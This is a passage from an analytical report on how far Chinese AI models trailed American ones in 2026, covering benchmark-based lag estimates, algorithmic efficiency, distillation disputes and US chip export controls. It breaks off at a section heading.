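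The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to top the web-page ranking. Its 48-point lead means voters would choose its page over Fable 5's about 57 times in 100. But in preliminary results on FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

The cybersecurity figures come mostly from a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far they get in turning each flaw into a working attack. The leading American models took full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none. But in a separate test, K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, released a month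 earlier, had reached only step 11 on average, so Chinese models were improving quickly even where they were furthest behind.

scaling01 converted K3's results into months using two indexes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average in which agentic tasks and short coding problems then made up 58 percent of the total. On this index, K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind, with a central estimate of about 1.5. On Epoch AI's index it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

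scaling01 prefers the second estimate because Epoch AI's method takes account of how hard each test is and depends less on weights that somebody has chosen. This seems right for general ability. The first index may still be a better guide to what customers will pay for, since it concentrates on work that businesses want done. When scaling01 wrote, Epoch AI had tested K3 on only a few benchmarks, and a preliminary calculation gave it 155.5. The later score of 157.3 is almost two points higher but still falls between the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months holds.

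The projected gap is longer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it offered only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimated the model's score at 161 and extended the recent trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers. If those trends continued, Moonshot would reach that score in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview, and Z.ai about a week later. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, the gap is roughly 7 to 12 months. The slower trend for China as a whole gives a gap of 11 months.

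These estimates are fragile because Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimated one of 158 to 166 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. If the true score is 158, K3 was already within a point of it in July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview. If it is 166, Moonshot would not match it until about March 2027 at its recent pace, a lag of about 11 months.

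Other estimates fall in the middle. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He called the months "denser" than before because models now improve more in each one.

### Do the tests treat Chinese models fairly?

CAISI is part of a government competing with China, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench because CAISI keeps its questions private. But CAISI chose its full set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch AI, which isn't a government body, reached almost the same result, giving DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5, the model CAISI had matched it with, 150.

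A better criticism of CAISI's eight-month estimate is that it was based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not the best Chinese model at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out the same week and scored nearly two points higher on Epoch AI's index, which is about six weeks of progress at the frontier. If CAISI had tested Kimi instead, it might have estimated a lag of six or seven months.

Private questions also have the advantage that nobody can train a model on them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed a brittleness in K3 that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to well-known benchmarks in a way that weakened its general ability. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the suspicion in *Import AI 465* is common. Epoch AI has seen some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively than others, so its own index may understate the gap. K3's scores would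 fit this explanation, but they would also fit distillation, since American safeguards make it hard to copy a model's hacking skills, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses.

Limits on tokens, by contrast, may exaggerate the gap. UK AISI and CAISI stopped each attempt at the network attack after 100 million tokens, so a model that writes more at every step runs out sooner, even if it would eventually have succeeded. UK AISI accepts that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its testers didn't spend time adapting the setup to each one. Moonshot, however, ran K3 at maximum effort for its published results, and Mowshowitz points out that K3 typically used many more tokens than the American models did. K3 therefore looks better in those results than it would under a strict limit. Neither kind of test measures how well it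 performs at a given cost, which matters to customers who pay by the token.

The joint test also measured the American models with their safeguards off, while K3 had no safeguards that stopped it from attempting attacks. This is the right comparison for a government that wants to know what each country can build. Customers can only use the American models with safeguards on, so for them the difference in hacking ability would be smaller.

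All these measurements date models by their public release, but developers use their models before then. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. Counting from that date instead of the announcement would add six weeks to the forward-looking gap. Chinese developers must also have finished models that they haven't released, so only the difference between the two delays affects the comparison. scaling01 suggests that longer American safety testing adds about a month. An unreleased model can speed up its developer's research, which may widen the lead, but it brings in no money to repay lenders.

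Finally, most indexes leave out what a model costs to run. At list prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A ranking that gave every model the same budget would have put the Chinese models closer to the frontier in summer 2026. But list prices don't show how many chips a model occupies. K3 has nearly twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a country with few chips can serve fewer people with a larger model. scaling01 argues that including size, efficiency and total computing power would make the American lead look larger.

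### What has happened since September

Chinese developers came closest to the frontier in late October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 23rd. The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7 percent, compared with 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran the same test itself and got 67 percent for Kimi, slightly above Moonshot's figure (字母榜, *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

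K3.1 Pro needed 150 million output tokens to do this well on the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Four days after the release, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index. Tests with unpublished questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the score, up from 45, and four complex agentic tasks make up 55 percent. The best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by three points on the old version. The gap was 12 points on the new version, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The harder tests probably account for most of the change, though Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked first on 28 October, may account for part of it. In a test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent.

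The gap then grew without any further change to the index. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came out on 3 December and scored 47. By 8 December the gap was 18 points, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. Chinese models had also lost some of their cost advantage. Z.ai's new GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

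Huxiu also compares the 18-point gap with a gap of only four points in January, but the January figure comes from an older version of the index. The 18 points also don't translate directly into months. Artificial Analysis has begun publishing a second index in its *AI 趋势* that uses item response theory, which should make the conversion easier. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American restrictions.

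Cybersecurity tests may become less useful for measuring the gap. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the model's weights. A low score on ExploitBench would partly reflect that decision, so it wouldn't show that Moonshot was unable to build a model that was better at hacking.

### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

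The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed from spring to autumn 2026 on Epoch AI's index, in the British cybersecurity tests and in the Bloomberg Intelligence figures. It has widened since late October on Artificial Analysis's new index, the only one of these measures with results for Fable 5.2 and MiniMax-M4. Six weeks is too short to establish a trend, particularly when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models in November. But release timing can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax-M4 and GLM-5.4 came out after the American models and were still far behind.

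The best estimate of the backward-looking gap in general ability in summer 2026 seems to be five to eight months. The gap was probably shorter for everyday coding and longer for research mathematics and long, difficult tasks. The general gap had probably grown by December, though nobody can yet say by how much.

By the lag formula, at twelvefold annual growth, a gap of five to eight months corresponds to about a three- to fivefold American advantage in effective compute. That is at most about half the tenfold hardware advantage that the Institute for Progress expects, so Chinese developers seem to have been making up for much of their chip shortage.

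## Technical studies of how followers catch up

Matching an existing AI model usually takes less compute than building the first of its kind. This may be how Chinese developers stay within months of American ones with about a tenth of the hardware. Methods and data improve with time, and a follower can also learn from the leader's papers, former employees and models. But the leader can use many of the same improvements. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if a new method helps both sides equally.

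### How quickly a known capability gets cheaper

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and the compute needed to match it falls by two-thirds each year. If the price of compute stays the same, a rival could match the model for about $333 million after one year and $111 million after two.

Researchers estimate the real rate by comparing models of similar ability. One method, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), takes the first model to reach a given capability level and finds later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. If there are at least three, researchers fit a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement is falling. Other studies fit a statistical model to compute, capability and release dates together. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this and produced the most widely cited estimate, that the requirement falls threefold a year.

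Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects results of both kinds and gives a best guess of tenfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher figure on one way of weighting the data.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty | $1 billion run after one year | After two years |
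|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times | $333 million | $111 million |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | | $286 million | $82 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 times | $167 million | $28 million |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 times | $100 million | $10 million |
| MIRI | 60 times | | $17 million | $0.3 million |

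The rate in the last row is unlikely to last, since it would let a small company copy a billion-dollar model after two years for the price of a house. All the estimates rely on little data, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold a year, but it is more likely that xAI trained its model inefficiently.

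The earlier estimate of an 11-month lag from a tenfold compute gap assumed that methods become three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the lag is about 7.5 months. This falls within the five-to-eight-month range for summer 2026, so Chinese developers might need no special shortcut to stay that close, if they can adopt new methods as soon as American developers do.

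Better algorithms alone probably can't explain such fast progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which is nearly six years older, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to better training data, including text that stronger models wrote. The tenfold estimate may therefore already include some gains from distillation.

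### Ideas, people and open weights

A follower can skip experiments that the leader has already tried, and just knowing that something is possible tells it where to spend its money. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems, but described it only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and probably used half the compute.

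OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and several rivals copied the approach within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a recurring cycle in which one developer jumps ahead, then the others work out how it did so and narrow the gap.

Copying ideas has limits. A follower that learned every detail of the leader's new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Denain and Wu's figures also suggest that MiniMax and Z.ai still have much to discover on their own.

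Chinese developers help each other by publishing their methods. DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. It also described a form of reinforcement learning that requires less computation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3. This sharing saves companies with small budgets from repeating each other's experiments.

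Open weights can save even more, because a developer can start from a finished model and pay only for the changes. American companies also use Chinese open models. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model, and the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The best American models are closed, so Chinese developers mostly build on each other's.

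Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but this probably helps the United States more than China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, a month later. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and many people concluded that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for $5.6 million.

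The figure of about $5.6 million comes from the technical report for V3, in which DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of that time went on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The run took about two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report stated that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the chips, about $60 million at roughly $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers, including those it shared with its parent company, had cost about $1.6 billion. A rival with only $5.6 million could not have built V3 unless it already had the chips and the expertise to use them.

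The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 was still cheap compared with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months earlier and took 31 million GPU hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. V3 needed fewer hours mainly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Google researchers had helped develop this approach, known as mixture of experts, years before, so DeepSeek was partly using a published idea.

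Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that the cost of V3 was roughly on trend. He guessed that methods were improving about fourfold a year, and V3 was somewhat weaker than the best American models, so he thought it would be normal for it to cost an eighth as much as American models from a year before. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares his fourfold figure with similar estimates.

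Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. V3, the base model for R1, came out seven and a half months after GPT-4o, which was probably the basis for o1. Even if training efficiency improved tenfold a year, that gap would account for only a fourfold reduction in compute. The rest could come from distillation, from R1 being slightly weaker, or from a wrong guess about o1.

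Later Chinese reports disclose costs only in part.

| Model | Hardware | Disclosed cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 512 H800s | $294,000 | Reasoning training on top of V3 |
| Pangu Ultra, from Huawei (April 2025) | 8,192 Huawei Ascend chips | None | |
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | 512 H800s | $535,000 | Reinforcement learning only |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | H800s, number undisclosed | None | |

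MiniMax's $535,000 is less than half a percent of the $141 million that Denain and Wu estimated for its research and training compute. When the press reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train, Moonshot replied that the number wasn't official and that the true cost was hard to calculate because so much of it was research. Huawei's report shows that Chinese chips can train a large model, but not that they can do so as cheaply as Nvidia's.

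### What a model learns from a stronger one's answers

In its original sense, distillation trains a "student" model to copy the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives one word a 70 percent chance and another 25 percent, the student learns that both were reasonable. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities, so a rival sees only the text. What people now call distillation is therefore mostly training on text from a stronger model, as Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

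A small model learns more from a stronger model's worked solutions than from answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model to solve school mathematics problems. The model got 3 percent right after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini. On a harder set of problems, it got 11 percent right with answers alone and only 12 to 16 percent with worked solutions.

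When DeepSeek released R1, it compared two ways of improving the reasoning of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47 percent of problems from a mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 73 percent when it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked answers. At least for a model of that size, training on a stronger model's answers worked clearly better than reinforcement learning alone.

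A student model can be too small to learn everything it is taught. DeepSeek gave the same training to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved only 29 percent of the competition problems. On a set of difficult science questions, it scored 34 percent, compared with 62 percent for the larger student and 72 percent for R1.

Copying can even make a model worse. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) trained four small models on a closed model's answers, which averaged only 247 tokens. The small models wrote shorter and shorter answers until their scores fell almost to zero. Methods that let them learn from their own attempts avoided this. An experienced developer would probably have spotted the problem and changed the data, but the result fits Lambert's view that using a rival's outputs well is a research problem.

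A model also has to be trained to recover from its own mistakes, which another model's successful answers can't teach it. Developers do this through reinforcement learning, where most of the compute is used to generate the model's own attempts. Everything after pre-training took about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek's original V3. For V3.2, a year later, DeepSeek reported that this later training used more than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. As this share grows, a follower can replace less of the work by training on a rival's outputs.

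Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Savings on a narrow skill can be much larger. As worked out earlier, a threefold reduction would nearly halve the lag caused by a tenfold compute gap.

### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's outputs to train their own models, in breach of its terms. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic wrote that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

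Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion at the equivalent stage of training, so this was enough to make a real difference. He thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to Congress, according to Defense One (2026). In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He named no company in his memo. He warned that the resulting products could appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks, according to the security association ASIS. If so, distillation would narrow the gap in test scores more than in real ability.

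The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

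Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, counting from 1 July rather than 9 June. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because training on a teacher model's answers comes early in a long process. Moonshot could still have learned from older Claude models.

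On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI dated the earliest activity it had seen to the first week of July. That is probably too late to explain much about K3, but early enough to have helped with K3.1 Pro in October.

China's Commerce Ministry replied in July that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). In September, several American agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot (Deccan Chronicle, *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*, 2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened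 countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

Thinking Machines' use of Moonshot's Kimi supports the ministry's point about American companies. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. DeepSeek answered more specifically in *Nature* in 2025, writing that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

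Outsiders can't check most of the American evidence, and similarity between models is a poor substitute. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) trained a Qwen model on 200 examples of Claude using software tools. Some of the Qwen model's habits then matched Claude's almost exactly, while others barely changed. Its responses also became more like those of DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied none of the training data.

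Chinese developers probably distilled American models on a large scale, but it seems less likely that this explains most of their progress. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation gives reasoning models a useful start but that Chinese developers would not slow down greatly without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies with less data of their own. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 is weak at hacking, which Claude refuses to demonstrate, but K3 is also weak at research mathematics, which Claude doesn't refuse to demonstrate.

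### Do new methods favour whoever has the most compute?

Followers would benefit less from new methods if those methods worked best in very large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the compute needed for a small run but cuts it a thousandfold for a huge one. A developer with more chips could then gain far more from the same method.

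Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various algorithmic improvements to measure the gains in efficiency. The improvements they tested added up to less than tenfold at small scale, whereas earlier research had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale.

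They extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 and attributed 88 percent of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They concluded that smaller developers have gained less from algorithmic progress than developers with more compute.

However, the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions depend on extending the results to training runs about 100,000 times as large. The study also didn't test improvements in reasoning training, and it relied on other research for the effect of better data. Progress in both areas has been fast recently.

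Even if the findings hold, they may not hurt Chinese developers much today. DeepSeek and Moonshot already use Transformers, in runs millions of times larger than these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the post-2017 improvements they tested helped about equally at every scale they tried. Models have also improved without extra compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

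Scale may matter more for discovering methods than for using them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. This helps American developers find the next advance first, but it also means that a follower who copies it saves more on development and testing.

If scale explained all the measured progress in methods, a follower would gain nothing by waiting for better methods and would have to match the leader's hardware. A tenfold gap in compute would then mean a lag of about 20 months, by the earlier calculation. The actual lag in summer 2026 was less than half that, so either most new methods also work well with the compute Chinese developers have, or copying has helped them a great deal.

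## What happened when the United States restricted chips and model access

If the American lead rests on compute, limiting Chinese developers' access to compute should lengthen that lead. US export controls have been a rough test of this idea since October 2022. The test was weak for most of that time because Chinese companies found other ways to get restricted chips. American companies were also buying far more chips every year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their spending from the effect of the controls. The restrictions of autumn 2026 go further, but they are only weeks old.

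### Four years of tightening and loosening

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has changed its policy on AI chips about twice a year.

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for the best AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extension to the slower versions that Nvidia had designed for China, such as the H800 | Tighter |
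| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Permission to sell H20s again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
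| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of licences for chips such as the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

DeepSeek benefited from a gap between the rules. It trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule had missed and Nvidia could sell to China legally for about a year. Its success in early 2025 showed what a Chinese developer could do with those chips.

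In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence. But it required an independent laboratory to check every shipment and exporters to list remote users from China and other embargoed countries (Federal Register, 2026). The investor newsletter *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Beijing has since been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

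Separately, American developers restricted access to their models. OpenAI stopped serving developers in China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies worldwide in September 2025. In summer 2026, the US government briefly curbed foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said the curbs were meant to protect infrastructure in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

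### What the November 2026 rule covers

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced American chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries.

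"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Linked data centres count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings.

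A data centre just below the limit could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months instead of two. Chinese companies can therefore still train a 2024-sized model abroad, but a current frontier model would take far too long. Unless Washington granted licences, they would need nearly 1,400 separate data centres to keep the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates they rent.

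Under a second requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except American companies that meet reporting requirements. The US government sees a high risk of smuggling in these five countries.

The rule leaves several openings:

- Officials review applications case by case, so they can approve large deals if they choose to.
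- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that already has all the chips it wants might accept that penalty.
- Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt. The same chips can train a model, so enforcement depends on knowing what each cluster is doing.
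- The wording covers exports and transfers abroad, which appears to leave out chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

The rule also removes a control on the weights of advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced the control, but nobody had enforced it.

The rule may not last in its present form. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the politics are unsettled. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who was then Nvidia's former chief executive. Huang had returned to the job by the end of the month, and the rule remained in place. Congress could write stricter limits into law, but in December 2025 it left the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve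 American customers before Chinese ones, out of the annual defence bill.

### How American developers made copying harder

Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot that month, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). That is about seven times the number Anthropic had reported in February.

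Parekh reports that Chinese researchers believe the newest GPT and Claude models have two kinds of protection. One is a statistical fingerprint, a pattern of word choices too slight for a reader to notice but detectable across many answers. It can't prevent copying but could help prove it. The other is to give worse answers to accounts that look suspicious.

Moonshot has responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. This seriously limits the clampdown, because a developer shut out of Claude and GPT can still distill a very strong model: one of Google's ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index in late October. The restrictions will work much better if every leading American developer adopts them, but Google and Meta compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, the two that have.

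### Delays at Chinese developers

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Business Times, cites unnamed sources on possible delays at two Chinese developers. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

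Moonshot is especially exposed because most of its Nvidia chips are in data centres outside China. It has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, Parekh reports. Z.ai, by contrast, has begun to run its own data centre on Chinese chips.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Z.ai's model was due in November and the chip rule took effect on the 19th, so the rule can hardly have caused the original delay. One source attributed part of the delay to safeguards against distillation, but large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. Meta, which faced no export controls, postponed its biggest Llama 4 model in 2025.

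Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of overseas computing, which hasn't happened. It also depends on what counts as a major release. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026. If K4 comes out in mid-2027, as the sources suggest it might, the gap between whole-numbered versions will again be about a year. Someone at Moonshot might also exaggerate the damage to excuse a late model or to get a larger share of scarce Chinese chips.

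Tencent's statements carry more weight because its president, Martin Lau, made them on the record to investors. He called the restrictions an obstacle for every Chinese company and expects the next version of Tencent's model to take longer, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (东方财富网, 2026). *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that Tencent has withdrawn from some prepaid contracts for computing power, but that its cloud revenue and its capacity to run finished models are unaffected for now. Alibaba has told investors that its cloud business will grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026).

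Lau's account makes economic sense, although companies sometimes blame governments for their own problems, even on the record. Training needs the best chips more than serving customers does, so a shortage of foreign chips should slow new models first.

The rule can't explain why the gap in benchmark scores grew after October. MiniMax-M4 came out two weeks after the rule took effect, so MiniMax must have done most of the training before then. Tighter limits on distillation had been in place for longer and could have contributed.

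### Where the estimate of nine months comes from

In October, DeepSeek researchers discussed how far behind Chinese models would fall if their developers could no longer distil American models at all. They estimated the current gap at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine. Parekh took these figures from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

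The estimate therefore predates the chip rule and concerns distillation alone. It is also informal, and nobody has published a calculation behind it. As a check, the formula used earlier implies that, at twelvefold annual growth, lengthening the lag from between three and six months to nine months is equivalent to losing a factor of about 1.9 to 3.5 in effective compute. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute distillation saves.

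Losing access to rented chips would add to this. If American companies took over every chip that ChinaTalk thinks China rents abroad, their compute advantage would rise from about 6:1 to 10:1, and the lag would grow by two and a half months. The effect on individual developers could be much larger, since one that lost four-fifths of its compute would fall back by almost eight months.

The restrictions on chips and model access would have their full effect only if both worked perfectly, but Moonshot has already found other models to distil and is trying to rent chips in Europe. A nine-month lag in 2027 is plausible on these numbers, though the evidence so far is mostly predictions.

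### Do the controls backfire?

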